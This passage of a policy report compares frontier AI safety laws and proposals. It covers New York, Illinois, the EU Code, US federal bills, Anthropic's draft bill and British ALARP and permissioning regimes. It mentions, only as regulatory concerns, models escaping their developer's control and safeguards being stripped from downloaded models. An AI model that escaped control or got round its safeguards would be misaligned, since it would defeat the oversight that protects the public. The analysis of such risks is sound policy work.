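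The amended Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Large developers will have to publish safety frameworks and follow them, according to Davis Polk's *New York joins California regulating development frontier AI models* (2026). Kodama and Chen note that New York requires more detail in the frameworks than California does, and gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident. The state's Department of Financial Services will have broad power to make rules under the Act, but the Act no longer bars developers from releasing a model that poses an unreasonable risk.

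Illinois enacted its Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act in July 2026. It goes beyond the other two states' laws by requiring an independent auditor to check each developer's compliance every year (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). Most of the Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, and the audits follow a year later (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois joins growing state level effort to regulate frontier AI*, 2026). Only the Attorney General can enforce the Act, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

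The Illinois Act also appears to leave the level of safety to the developer. LegiScan's summary of the bill, *IL SB0315* (2026), mainly lists duties to publish a framework, assess risks, report incidents and undergo audits. In a version from before the bill's final passage, the Illinois General Assembly required the framework to cover how a developer reviews the adequacy of its safeguards when deciding whether to deploy a model. An auditor could confirm that a developer had carried out this review even if the developer had set itself a low standard.

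In all three states, the enforcer would normally have to prove the violation. That should be easier than proving an unreasonable risk, because the main evidence is often the developer's published framework and the record of what the developer did. But if the framework is vague, for example promising only "appropriate" safeguards, the state and the developer must still argue about how much safety is enough.

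### How does the EU Code treat acceptable risk?

The European Union requires developers to justify the standard they choose. Under its AI Act, providers of the most capable general-purpose models must assess and mitigate systemic risks (large-scale dangers such as help with biological weapons or loss of control over a model). A voluntary Code of Practice describes one way to comply. Kodama and Chen list OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI among the companies that have signed its safety and security chapter.

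A signatory to the Code must set out in advance how it will decide whether a systemic risk is acceptable, and justify that method. Usually it defines measurable tiers of capability for each risk. It then applies them with a safety margin, and may go ahead with the model only if it concludes that the risks are acceptable. In its report to the EU's AI Office, it must explain in detail why it reached that conclusion and what would undermine it. This is close to a safety case, but the Code sets no numerical limit on risk and imposes no ALARP duty.

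The Code also affects the quality of the evidence, because a signatory should normally have independent evaluators test each new frontier model unless it counts as "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one. The Code recommends at least 20 business days for this testing. Evaluators may need access to a version of the model with minimal safeguards, where this is compatible with security, which would help them find out what an attacker could do after getting past the misuse filter.

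A company that declines to sign, as Meta did, must still comply with the Act. Under Article 55, it "shall demonstrate alternative adequate means of compliance" for the European Commission to assess. In its guidelines, the Commission suggests that the company compare its own measures with the Code's and explain any gaps. The Commission also warns that the company may receive more requests for information and for access to its models.

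Signatories and non-signatories must therefore both justify themselves to a regulator, but this is not the same as a reverse burden in court. Before it can fine a provider, the Commission must establish a breach of the Act and find that it was intentional or negligent. If a developer had left out the misuse filter, the Commission could demand its reasons and evidence. A poor answer would make the Commission's case easier to prove, but Article 55 does not require a court to presume that the developer is at fault. The Commission has been able to enforce these rules only since August 2026, so courts have had little time to settle how good an answer must be.

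### The federal proposals of 2026

In September 2026 three US senators were negotiating a bill that would give AI developers a duty of care and let the federal government block the release of models it judged unsafe. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) relays a Reuters report whose sources were two Senate aides and two other people familiar with the talks. The negotiators were John Thune, the majority leader, Ted Cruz, who chairs the Commerce Committee, and Amy Klobuchar, the senior Democrat involved. They had not published a text by mid-September.

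Under the reported terms, developers of the most advanced models would have to design them "with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks". That phrase does not specify how much a developer must spend, or whether a developer that sincerely pursued the goal and failed has broken the law. A company could challenge a decision to block its model in federal court. The senators would therefore need to decide whether the government must prove the model is dangerous, or may block it because the company has not shown it is safe. If their bill did not specify this, a court might leave the burden on the government, as the plurality did in the Benzene case.

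The draft would also override state AI laws, so it could displace the frameworks and audits that California, New York and Illinois require. There was still dispute over who would run the safety tests. Klobuchar wanted developers to work with government experts to verify and test their models.

A separate House bill would give the main role to private auditors. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, want large frontier developers to undergo independent audits and publish transparency reports, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*. As described there, the bill is closer to the Illinois Act than to the Senate plan.

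The Future of Life Institute, the campaign group behind two of the liability bills described earlier, has also proposed a federal law. Its *AI Threat Prevention Act*, published on 4 December 2026, would require independent safety testing before anyone uses or deploys systems that could enable cyberattacks, help build chemical or biological weapons, or evade human control. It would ban the most dangerous systems outright. The institute's short summary does not specify what a system must score to pass, or whether an inconclusive result would count against the developer, so it is unclear whether developers would have to prove safety or only submit to a test.

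The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, another 2026 federal bill, also relies on prohibition, as its title indicates. Under an outright ban, the dispute is over whether a developer's system belongs to the banned class. The developer cannot defend itself by showing that it took reasonable care or that another safeguard would have cost too much. The enforcer would normally have to prove that the system falls within the ban, unless the statute shifted that burden to the developer.

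## How have AI companies, governments and safety regulators responded?

By late 2026 several of the largest AI companies were asking governments for binding safety rules. They and their critics have argued mostly about general questions of AI regulation: testing, auditing and who may stop a release. They have hardly discussed ALARP, but they have discussed the burden of proof, mainly because of a draft federal bill that Anthropic wrote and Politico obtained in October 2026.

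### Who would have to prove the danger under Anthropic's draft?

Anthropic had been circulating its draft AI safety bill confidentially in Congress. Stanciuc reports in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026) that the bill would let the government block a model's release or use only if the risk was foreseeable and imminent. The model would also have to threaten more than $1 billion of damage, or death or serious injury to more than 50 people, through a biological weapon, a cyberattack or escape from its developer's control.

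Independent evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and check the models. A developer could pay its own evaluator, as long as the payment did not depend on the result. An evaluator who found an imminent risk would have 72 hours to report it. TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026) reports that Commerce would then present the evidence to a federal judge in Washington, who would decide whether to stop the release. No other agency could suspend a model.

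The government would therefore bear the burden of proof, and if the judge was undecided, the release would normally go ahead. Under the reported terms, a developer would not have to show that its model was safe, or that it could not reasonably have made the model safer.

The word "imminent" matters as much as the burden. In the earlier example of a £10 billion attack on a power grid, the chance of an attack without the misuse filter was 40 in 10,000, or 0.4%. The damage is far above the draft's threshold, but a judge would be unlikely to call such an improbable attack imminent. The developer could probably release the model without the filter, although an ALARP duty would require the filter.

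Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, wrote that Anthropic's draft bill would arguably make a dangerous model legally harder to stop than it is today. Congress has passed no general law on frontier AI safety, but the Trump administration already intervenes. The advocacy group ARI (2026) wrote in August that the administration was regularly preventing releases "based on unspecified criteria". In June, the administration made Anthropic suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks, according to New Vision's *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers* (2026), an AFP report. Developers can fairly complain that the criteria are unpublished, but Congress could publish them without also requiring that a catastrophe be imminent or making the government prove its case to a judge before intervening.

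Critics compared Anthropic's draft with the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), the audit bill from Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan. According to CFO Dive, the bill would let the Commerce Department suspend or restrict a model after making a written finding of "imminent catastrophic risk". An online analysis, *Congress moves at tech pace*, notes that the bill uses the same thresholds of 50 casualties or $1 billion. The two texts therefore differ mainly in whether the model stays available while the government and the developer disagree. Anthropic's draft keeps it available until Commerce persuades a judge, whereas a developer under the FRONTIER Act would presumably have to challenge the finding with its model already suspended. Commerce must identify the danger in both cases, so neither text reverses the burden of proof.

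Much of the other criticism concerned the evaluators. Hashim objected that they could certify themselves, without a licence or set standards. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, expected them to compete by offering the least demanding checks at the lowest price. He still called the draft "pretty reasonable" and said it was more than other frontier labs had done, though weaker than the FRONTIER Act. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, said the draft made him "viscerally angry".

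The draft would also override some state laws on disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting. In June, Anthropic had written that states should keep their full authority unless there was a strong federal law. After the criticism, it told lawmakers that the draft was "not precise enough" on this point and that it would rewrite that part. Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, said the company had put its existing policy ideas into legislative language because policymakers had asked it to, and that the draft left out some of what the company ultimately wanted. Mowshowitz (2026) replied in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* that offering such a text as a starting point was itself a very bad sign.

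Few of these critics discussed the burden of proof by name. One who did was Neely (2026), an Australian consultant, in a short comment titled *Anthropic drafted an AI safety bill with court-enforced release blocks*. He thought the bill would be "won or lost" on its definitions, the burden of proof, the meaning of "imminent" and who may apply to the court. He also asked whether governments should let a company write the first draft of its own liability test.

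Anthropic had proposed a broader blocking power four months earlier. Its June framework would let governments block or deter the deployment of models that posed a "significant risk of catastrophic harm", with fines tied to global revenue, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*. The October draft's blocking power covers three of the four kinds of danger that Quartz (2026) lists in that framework, but not AI that speeds up AI development. "Significant" is also a lower threshold than "imminent", because a risk can be large without being about to happen. A company spokesperson nevertheless said the bill represented the framework's proposals.

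### Amodei's plan and the charge of regulatory capture

On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive set out a third version in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), with five principles for federal legislation: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators embedded in the companies, speed limits on AI that improves itself, and control over the industry's overall pace.

*Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) quotes the details. A company would assess the risks whenever it began training a new frontier model or started using one internally. Government agencies, or outside organisations licensed by the government, would test the models. Licensing these organisations would answer one of the main complaints about the October draft. The government could also block commercial releases and internal training that presented "an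 unacceptable risk to the public", through a well-defined administrative process meant to prevent arbitrary or secret decisions.

That power is wider than the one in the October draft because it covers training as well as release, and an unacceptable risk need not be imminent. But the wording does not specify who bears the burden of proof. A statute could require the agency to show that the risk was unacceptable, as OSHA must show a significant risk, or let the agency refuse permission because the company had not shown that the risk was acceptable, as the FDA can with a new drug.

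Amodei also wrote that nobody can reduce risks to zero but that the right choices "can make them very small". An ALARP duty is based on the same idea but adds a rule for when a developer may stop reducing risk. Amodei's principles contain no such rule, although the word "unacceptable" implies some limit. He rejected a general pause as infeasible and undesirable.

The same day, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman published *People must remain in control of the future*, which argued for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Under their plan, labs would prove their safeguards before crossing each new threshold, according to VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*. Of all these company proposals, it comes closest to putting a burden of proof on the developer. However, Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter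 than people AI can get*, describes limits that the labs would agree among themselves, so the plan still falls well short of section 40. For a lab's failure to prove its safeguards to have legal consequences, a legislature would have to specify who judges the proof and what happens to a lab that goes ahead without it.

| Proposal (2026) | When a model would be stopped | How |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's framework, June | Significant risk of catastrophic harm | Government blocks or deters deployment |
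| FRONTIER Act, July | Imminent catastrophic risk | Commerce makes a written finding |
| Anthropic's draft bill, October | Foreseeable and imminent risk above the casualty or damage threshold | Commerce persuades a federal judge |
| Amodei's plan, November | Unacceptable risk to the public | Government decides through an administrative process |
| OpenAI's statement, November | Lab has not proved its safeguards before the next threshold | Labs follow shared limits |

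David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's science and technology council, called Amodei's plan obvious "regulatory capture", meaning that large companies would use the rules to protect themselves from competitors. He argued that big labs can absorb the fixed costs of compliance, especially when they sell a single family of models, but that the plan would not work for the many small custom models businesses now use.

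This objection is about the cost of regulation, and it applies whoever has the burden of proof. A size threshold would answer part of it. Anthropic's June framework covered only companies with more than $500 million of AI revenue or more than $1 billion of research spending, and only models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. VandeHei and Allen point out that such a threshold has a drawback, because safety advocates worry about smaller models that people can download and strip of their safeguards.

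An ALARP duty would treat Sacks's small models differently. If a custom model for sorting invoices could do very little harm, few precautions would be worth their cost, and its maker could lawfully leave most of them out. But the maker would still have to pay someone to assess the risk and record the reasons, and under the British approach it could not use a lack of money as an excuse. Reversing the burden of proof would make those records more important, so it would probably add to the fixed costs that Sacks complains about.

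Others distrusted the plan's source. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, reported a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic. After Amodei published his first essay on pacing in September, Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed that a commercial race makes the dangers worse. But he noted that Anthropic was winning that race and questioned whether the industry should police itself. Amodei answered in November that no one should trust self-regulation as a complete solution, because one company's defection could put the public at risk.

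The plan's prospects depend on Congress, where Democrats take control of both houses in January 2027. Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia University, told Newsweek that Democrats would try to regulate AI but that the Trump administration would veto any bill they passed.

### Do the companies' own rules promise ALARP?

Until legislation passes, the most detailed commitments are the ones companies have written for themselves. To determine what these oblige each company to do, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) assessed 12 published safety frameworks against 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in other high-risk industries. Ziosi and colleagues found that most frontier developers rely on capability thresholds rather than a test like ALARP.

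In October 2024 Anthropic promised to keep risks "below acceptable levels". OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 called for safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, and Google DeepMind said in September 2025 that its pre-launch reviews would show how it had reduced risks to "manageable levels". OpenAI's phrase is perhaps the nearest to "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). But a company that promises sufficient safeguards can stop adding them once it judges them sufficient, without explaining why the next one would have cost too much. Companies revise these policies often, so later versions may promise more or less.

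In *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, OpenAI introduced safety cases and a review at each stage as a model moves from research to staff use and then to release. Within the company, this puts the burden of proof on those who want the model to advance. A safety case would show that risk is as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP) only if OpenAI also required it to justify rejecting further safeguards. OpenAI also sets the test and judges whether it has been met, so it can change the test whenever it likes, which a developer could not do with a statutory duty.

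As a precaution, Anthropic waits 14 days after training each new model before using it for research to improve future models. It has also postponed training its next model from November to January to improve security and alignment. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay. In an ALARP argument, the company would also have to justify choosing 14 days over 30 by comparing the burden of the extra 16 days with the risk they would remove.

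### What has the British government promised?

Labour's 2024 manifesto promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". In *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level*, Ritchie urged a government led by Andy Burnham to deliver it. At that point Britain still left AI mostly to existing regulators. A minister, Baroness Lloyd, described this as regulating AI systems "at the point of use".

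Ritchie, who co-wrote a book chapter on British AI regulation, accepts that regulating how AI is used works for many everyday uses. But if models need to resist attempts to get round their safeguards, a regulator can ask either the few developers or the thousands of businesses that use their models. Those businesses usually lack the expertise and access to fix the problem. Ritchie compares this to cars, where some rules govern driving and others require cars to have seat belts. Some dangers, such as a model that escapes human control, may have no user to regulate.

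The government's AI Security Institute already tests frontier models, but it cannot compel a company to cooperate or to fix what it finds. Ritchie takes seriously the objection that companies would share less with the institute if a regulator might use the information against them, and proposes keeping the two bodies separate, with strict limits on what they exchange. He also suggests that voluntary testing has its own legal risk, because a company that learns of a new danger from the institute and does nothing may be easier to sue for negligence. Similarly, in *Baker*, the companies that understood the danger of noise earliest were the first required to act on it.

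Ritchie proposes enforcing the voluntary commitments that most frontier companies made at Seoul in 2024 to identify and manage risks, test models before deployment and be open with government about it. A regulator with that power would be new for Britain. But enforcing those commitments would not by itself require companies to reduce risk as far as reasonably practicable, and Ritchie does not ask for a reverse burden of proof. The polls he cites, including one in which 89% of the public wanted an independent AI regulator, measure support for regulation rather than for either of those rules.

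By the end of November 2026, Prime Minister Burnham was calling for a global pact based on the principle that humans must always control AI. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed the idea, according to VandeHei and Allen. Such a pact would set an aim for governments, but it would not create a duty that British courts could enforce against developers unless Parliament also legislated.

### HSE already applies the test to AI at work

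Britain has an ALARP duty that covers some uses of AI. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE) says the Health and Safety at Work Act 1974 applies whatever technology an employer uses, because its duties set goals. An employer whose use of AI affects health and safety at work must assess the risks and introduce controls that reduce them so far as is reasonably practicable. HSE says this should include dealing with cyber security threats.

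If a forklift steered by an AI system hit a warehouse worker, HSE could prosecute the warehouse under section 2, as it could for any other unsafe equipment. Section 40 would then require the warehouse to prove that it could not reasonably have done more. Employers who use AI are therefore already subject to an ALARP standard with a reverse burden, a combination missing from the main AI research proposals.

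It is much less clear what would count as good practice. HSE says it wants to reach a point where AI risk is "no longer novel" and employers manage it like any other risk. In a newer version of the statement, HSE says it plans to publish guidance during 2026/27 on how health and safety law applies to AI. Its other work includes research on AI in major-hazard industries and on whether people who rely on AI there become worse at making safety decisions themselves. Until there are recognised standards, an employer would have to work from first principles, often without knowing how the developer trained or tested the model.

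HSE also oversees AI in the design, manufacture and supply of machinery and other products for workplaces. In its statement, HSE does not discuss frontier developers or section 3, but it describes health and safety law as resting on the idea that whoever creates a risk can control it best. Ritchie uses much the same reasoning to argue for regulating developers.

### Could section 3 reach a frontier developer?

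Section 3 covers the risks that an employer's business creates for the public. On an ordinary reading, an AI developer's business includes training and releasing models. The section also applies outside factories and to harm away from the employer's premises.

The Luton Airport case gives some support for applying the Health and Safety at Work Act to an AI developer. The jury convicted C-T Aviation, which had only designed the road layout. A prosecutor might argue that a developer that omits a misuse filter has similarly designed something that other people will foreseeably use dangerously. If the argument succeeded, section 40 of the Act would also require the developer to prove that doing more was not reasonably practicable.

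One obstacle is that the 1974 Act applies in Great Britain, while most frontier developers do much of their work in the United States. Google DeepMind, which has its headquarters in London, would be a more natural defendant than a company that trains its models in California and merely sells access to British customers.

Section 3 also protects only health and safety, so it would be a weak protection against AI disasters that mainly destroy money or data. Suppose £9 billion of the damage from the £10 billion grid attack would be economic loss and £1 billion would be death and injury. A filter that lowered the chance of the attack by 30 in 10,000 would avert £30 million of expected harm, but only £3 million of the kind section 3 covers. With a disproportion factor of 3, the developer could refuse to spend more than £9 million on it, so the £20 million filter would not be reasonably practicable.

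The prosecutor would also have to prove a material risk first. After a fatal attack this might be fairly easy, if investigators could trace the attack to the model. Before any injury it would be harder under *Chargot*, and the developer would argue that a catastrophe that has never happened is merely hypothetical, and that a deliberate crime is different from a lorry driver's carelessness. The Tangerine and Veolia rulings suggest that the test is whether the developer could foresee that kind of danger, but neither case involved an attacker who set out to cause the harm.

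A prosecution after a death therefore looks possible in principle, at least against a developer with substantial operations in Britain. It would be a new use of the section, and HSE describes its work on AI largely in terms of workplaces. A specific duty written by Parliament would be a better basis for supervising models before release.

### Workplace AI rules in Australia

Australia's model safety law, like the British Act, applies regardless of technology, so it already covers businesses that use AI. New South Wales addresses AI more directly in its Work Health and Safety Amendment (Digital Work Systems) Bill 2025, which defines a digital work system as an algorithm, artificial intelligence, automation, online platform or software. A business that allocates work through such a system must ensure, so far as is reasonably practicable, that doing so does not put workers' health and safety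 at risk. It must consider whether the system produces unreasonable workloads, performance targets or surveillance, or discriminates between workers. The bill also lets union officials with entry permits inspect these systems when they suspect a breach.

These duties fall on the business that gives out the work, so a delivery company whose software sets impossible schedules would be an obvious target for prosecution, but the laboratory that trained the underlying model would not. The state also keeps the Australian rule on proof, so the prosecutor would have to show that a slower schedule was reasonably practicable.

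## Should developers need permission first, or face enforcement afterwards?

Regulators could check that developers have met a duty to reduce risk as far as reasonably practicable either in advance or afterwards. Britain enforces this duty in both ways. Under ordinary health and safety law, a firm acts first, and inspectors may later visit, order changes or prosecute. A warehouse, for example, can open without HSE's permission. In a permissioning regime, such as the one for nuclear reactors, an activity may not start or continue until a regulator has accepted the operator's safety case or granted a licence.

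Enforcement afterwards can still begin before an accident. An inspector who finds a breach can serve an improvement notice, which sets a deadline for correcting it. If the inspector believes that an activity involves a risk of serious personal injury, they can serve a prohibition notice to stop it at once, without a court order. The firm can appeal to an employment tribunal, but a prohibition notice normally stays in force during the appeal.

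In 2013 inspectors issued a notice prohibiting the use of the stairways to a helicopter deck on one of Chevron's North Sea platforms, because they thought corrosion had made the stairways unsafe. Chevron later had the metal tested, and it was strong enough. The UK Supreme Court held in 2018 that the tribunal reviewing the notice could rely on those tests, even though the inspectors did not have them when they acted. An inspector can act on incomplete evidence, but a tribunal may cancel the notice if better evidence emerges. An AI regulator with similar powers could halt a model as soon as it discovered a serious danger, but it would have to discover the danger in time.

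### Nuclear sites

The Nuclear Installations Act 1965 prohibits anyone from operating a reactor without a site licence from the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR). ONR has broad discretion over whether to grant a licence and on what terms, according to 39 Essex Chambers' *The Nuclear Regulatory Review and Nuclear Site Licensing* (2026). ONR attaches 36 standard conditions to every licence, several of which require safety cases.

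ONR's *Licensing nuclear installations* (2026) describes a process with several stages:

1. The applicant sets up an organisation that can run the site safely, and prepares its arrangements for complying with the licence conditions.
2. It applies for a licence, with a report showing that the site is suitable.
3. ONR assesses the application, consults other bodies and decides.
4. The new licensee writes a pre-construction safety report before it starts any building work that matters for nuclear safety, which typically means pouring the first structural concrete. ONR can also make this work depend on its permission.
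5. The licensee develops further arrangements for commissioning and operating the plant.

ONR sees advantages in granting the licence long before construction, because the licence conditions then govern the rest of the design work.

The applicant has the burden of proof throughout. According to ONR's *The Processing of Licence Applications for New Nuclear Sites*, the regulator must be satisfied with the safety case and the site before it can grant a licence, so it has to refuse if it is undecided. A refused applicant would normally have to seek judicial review, in which a court decides whether ONR acted lawfully, not whether the plant is safe.

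A licence does not protect the operator from prosecution under the 1974 Act. The 1965 Act also makes the operator liable for nuclear damage without proof of fault.

### Offshore platforms after Piper Alpha

On 6 July 1988 an explosion and fire destroyed Piper Alpha, an oil and gas platform in the North Sea, and killed 167 people. Workers on the night shift had started a pump without knowing that the day shift had removed its safety valve for maintenance, and gas leaked out. Government inspectors had visited the platform the month before. Lord Cullen, the judge who led the public inquiry, found their inspection superficial.

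Cullen's 1990 report recommended that every operator submit a safety case to the regulator, and that HSE take over from the Department of Energy, which was also responsible for oil production. The government accepted all 106 recommendations, and the first safety case regulations followed in 1992.

An operator must now submit its safety case well before it starts production, and may not operate until the regulator accepts it. In the case, the operator must show that it has identified the hazards that could cause a major accident, controlled the risks and set up an adequate management system. Acceptance means that the regulator thinks the arrangements as a whole are likely to comply with the law if the operator carries them out, but it does not certify that the platform is safe. The operator must review the case at least every five years and get the regulator to accept any major changes.

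If the regulator refuses to accept the safety case, the operator can appeal to the Secretary of State, but it may not start production while it waits. Once the regulator accepts the case, the operator commits an offence if it departs from the procedures in it. The operator has a defence if it proves, for example, that following them would have been worse for safety and that there was no time to revise the case. The 1974 Act also continues to apply.

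### Chemical sites

The Control of Major Accident Hazards Regulations (COMAH) are less strict about permission. The operator of a site with large quantities of dangerous substances must send a safety report to HSE and the environmental regulator, which act together. The report must demonstrate that the operator has taken "all measures necessary" to prevent major accidents, which HSE interprets by reference to ALARP. Operators of sites with smaller quantities must have a prevention policy but do not have to submit a report.

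The regulators examine the report and send the operator their conclusions, but they do not formally accept it or grant a licence. The operator of a new site must wait for those conclusions before building. The operator of an existing site must also make its case in writing, but it can keep operating while the regulators read its latest report. The regulators need a reason to intervene, and they must stop the site if they find its precautions seriously deficient.

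In December 2005 a fuel tank overflowed at the Buncefield oil depot in Hertfordshire. The vapour exploded and injured 43 people. The depot was regulated under the COMAH rules, but that did not protect the site's operator from prosecution, and a court later fined the company £1.45 million.

| | Nuclear site | Offshore platform | Large chemical site |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the operator submits | Licence application, then safety cases for later stages | Safety case | Safety report |
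| What the regulator decides | Whether to grant a licence, and whether later stages may go ahead | Whether the arrangements are likely to comply with the law | Whether the precautions are seriously deficient |
| If the regulator is undecided | No licence | No production | A new site waits, but an existing site continues |
| How the operator can object | Usually judicial review | Appeal to the Secretary of State | Contest an order to stop |
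| Liability after clearance | Remains | Remains | Remains |

### Does permission make an industry safer?

Nobody has shown convincingly that safety cases are effective. Buhl and colleagues found little empirical evidence for them and add that such evidence is difficult to produce. They cite research showing that practitioners mostly consider safety cases effective, but many practitioners earn their living by writing or reviewing them. No accident in British waters has killed as many people since the Piper Alpha disaster in 1988, which is encouraging, but such accidents were already rare, and the safety case was only one of many changes that followed the disaster.

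A regulator can also accept a good safety case for a badly maintained platform. Between 2004 and 2007, HSE inspected nearly 100 offshore installations whose safety cases it had already accepted. It found widespread problems with the maintenance of safety-critical equipment, so inspections were still needed after permission had been given.

The Nimrod disaster is the best-known British example of a safety case that failed. In September 2006 an RAF Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in flight, and all 14 people on board died. Fuel had probably leaked onto a hot-air pipe. BAE Systems had completed a safety case for the Nimrod fleet less than two years earlier, but it missed this danger.

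Charles Haddon-Cave, the barrister who led the Nimrod Review, reported in 2009 that the safety case had become a paperwork exercise. The people who produced it assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for decades, so they were documenting a conclusion they had already reached. BAE Systems had left about 40% of the hazards "open" and 30% "unclassified", but the Ministry of Defence and its independent adviser, QinetiQ, signed off the work.

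This is a serious warning for frontier AI, where a developer may be just as confident in a model that has caused no harm so far. But it is weaker evidence against permissioning. The ministry owned the aircraft and was BAE's customer, so no outside regulator with the power to ground the fleet had examined the case. Haddon-Cave wanted to keep the method, but with shorter documents that the people operating the aircraft would understand and use.

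### How a regulator can end up asking for too much

Sixteen years later, the Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce also found that safety cases had become paper exercises, although in nuclear power an independent regulator did examine them. The taskforce's main complaint, however, was excessive caution. Its final report, *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025* (Fingleton, 2025), called Britain the most expensive place in the world to build nuclear projects and argued that ALARP sometimes worked as a "ratchet" that demanded ever lower risks for negligible benefit.

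One example is ONR's benchmark for radiation exposure outside a nuclear site in normal operation. ONR starts from a broadly acceptable risk of death of one in a million a year. It assumes that each sievert of radiation adds 5 percentage points to a person's chance of dying from cancer, and that this added risk falls in proportion to the dose. Dividing one in a million by 5% gives 0.00002 sieverts, or 0.02 millisieverts, a year. The average person in Britain receives about 2.7 millisieverts a year, mostly from natural sources and medical procedures, and a single transatlantic flight adds about 0.08.

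ONR's inspectors do not normally press for improvements below this benchmark, but the taskforce found that both sides treated it as a target.

Good practice can also become stricter over time. When a new plant adopts a better safeguard, inspectors may expect the next plant to have it too, even if the danger has not grown. When Hitachi-GE proposed a boiling water reactor for Britain, some ONR inspectors wanted it to meet the 30-centimetre lifting limit used at Sizewell B, a different kind of reactor. One suggested alternative would have required a 230-metre ramp structure. ONR eventually accepted the original design, after considerable delay and expense.

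Operators contribute to the problem by giving way. Fingleton reports that they often add a precaution they consider unnecessary because they expect this to take less effort than challenging the regulator. They are more likely to do so when the regulator can withhold permission. Suppose a regulator asks for the £20 million misuse filter when it would avert only £2 million of expected harm, so the developer has no duty to install it. If arguing the point would delay the release by five weeks, at £5 million a week, the delay would cost £25 million and installing the filter would be cheaper. The regulator can therefore get more than the law requires without having to defend its demand.

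Some operators do resist. The Atomic Weapons Establishment, which makes Britain's nuclear warheads, saved about £94 million and nine months by persuading its regulators to accept more proportionate earthquake protection for a new building.

The taskforce's report does not cite sources for its case studies, partly to let people speak openly, so readers cannot easily check them. The taskforce also attributes high costs to weak commercial incentives, indecisive government and a shortage of skills, so its report does not show how much of the cost comes from ALARP. It did not recommend abolishing licences. It said the industry has an excellent safety record, and it wanted regulators to apply ALARP with more restraint.

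### What ONR and the government did next

ONR conceded part of the criticism before the final report. Writing for ONR, Grant (2025) said in *Response to the Nuclear Task Force Interim Report* that operators do not often challenge its decisions and that it was looking for ways to assure them that challenge was welcome. ONR hoped to decide on reactor designs within two years and site licences within one, if the technology was mature and applicants submitted good evidence.

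In June 2026, ONR replaced two guides to safety cases with a single simpler one, according to its *Nuclear safety cases reset to remove complexity and duplication* (2026). It also consulted on new Safety Assessment Principles, the main document its inspectors use. The Nuclear Industry Association's *Nuclear industry and public invited to shape new safety rules* (2026) gives December 2026 as the publication date for the new principles.

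The government softened one important recommendation. Fingleton wanted ministers to direct ONR to treat any broadly acceptable risk as ALARP unless there were strong reasons not to. In its March 2026 response, *Building our nuclear nation*, the government said it would instead ask an expert panel to clarify what "broadly acceptable" and "tolerable" mean for nuclear power, and would go further only if that did not work. It left the legal dose limits and the model linking dose to cancer unchanged.

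The taskforce's proposed replacement for gross disproportion, which the government has not adopted as drafted, would also take into account whether a precaution might prevent a desirable activity. 39 Essex Chambers' *The Nuclear Regulation Bill* (2026) warns that such a change could affect every high-hazard industry under the 1974 Act. An AI developer would certainly object to precautions on this ground, since it could say that almost any strict safeguard prevents some useful application.

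The UK's nuclear regulatory reforms have progressed more slowly than ministers promised. Wangmo (2026), in *Government ‘slow walking’ on delivering nuclear regulatory overhaul*, reports that the Centre for British Progress, a think tank, found significant progress on only 10 of the 47 recommendations by the end of September. Some clarifications of the risk definitions were more than 90 days late. Andy Stirling and Phil Johnstone object to the direction of the reforms, arguing in Policy Brief's *UK Civil-Military Nuclear Policy* (2026) that the government is relying on assumption instead of evidence and playing down the safety risks. It is too early to tell whether the changes will make nuclear power cheaper or less safe.

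### ControlAI's three licences

ControlAI, a campaign group, wants Britain to require permission for frontier AI. In ControlAI's *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*, the AI Security Institute would become an independent statutory regulator that issued three kinds of licence:

- A training licence for anyone who trains a model with more than 10²⁵ operations. The applicant would submit detailed plans for reducing risk, including how it would shut down a system that posed an unacceptable risk.
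- A compute licence for data centres and cloud providers above 10¹⁷ operations a second. They would have to track their hardware and check who their customers were.
- An application licence for businesses that build on a licensed model. Approval would be automatic if the application did not significantly increase the model's capabilities.

The thresholds are low. The training threshold is a tenth of the one in California's SB 53, and a data centre just above the compute threshold would need more than three years at full speed to train a covered model.

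ControlAI would also prohibit some systems outright, even below those thresholds, including those that surpass human intelligence in general tasks, escape their designated environments or improve other AI systems. The last prohibition would forbid Anthropic's current use of its models for research on their successors. A security board could order the shutdown of a model or application.

The plan puts the burden on the developer, who should not develop or deploy a system without a "robust safety case" about its dangerous capabilities. But it does not set a limit on risk or adopt ALARP, so it leaves open how safe a licensed model must be. It also provides no appeal. A developer that had done everything reasonably practicable could still lose its licence if the regulator found its safety case unconvincing.

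### Would permission suit frontier AI?

The best reason to require permission first is that some harm is irreversible. A prosecutor can punish a warehouse operator after an accident and deter the next one, but a large enough AI disaster may leave no company able to pay for the damage and no second chance to prevent one.

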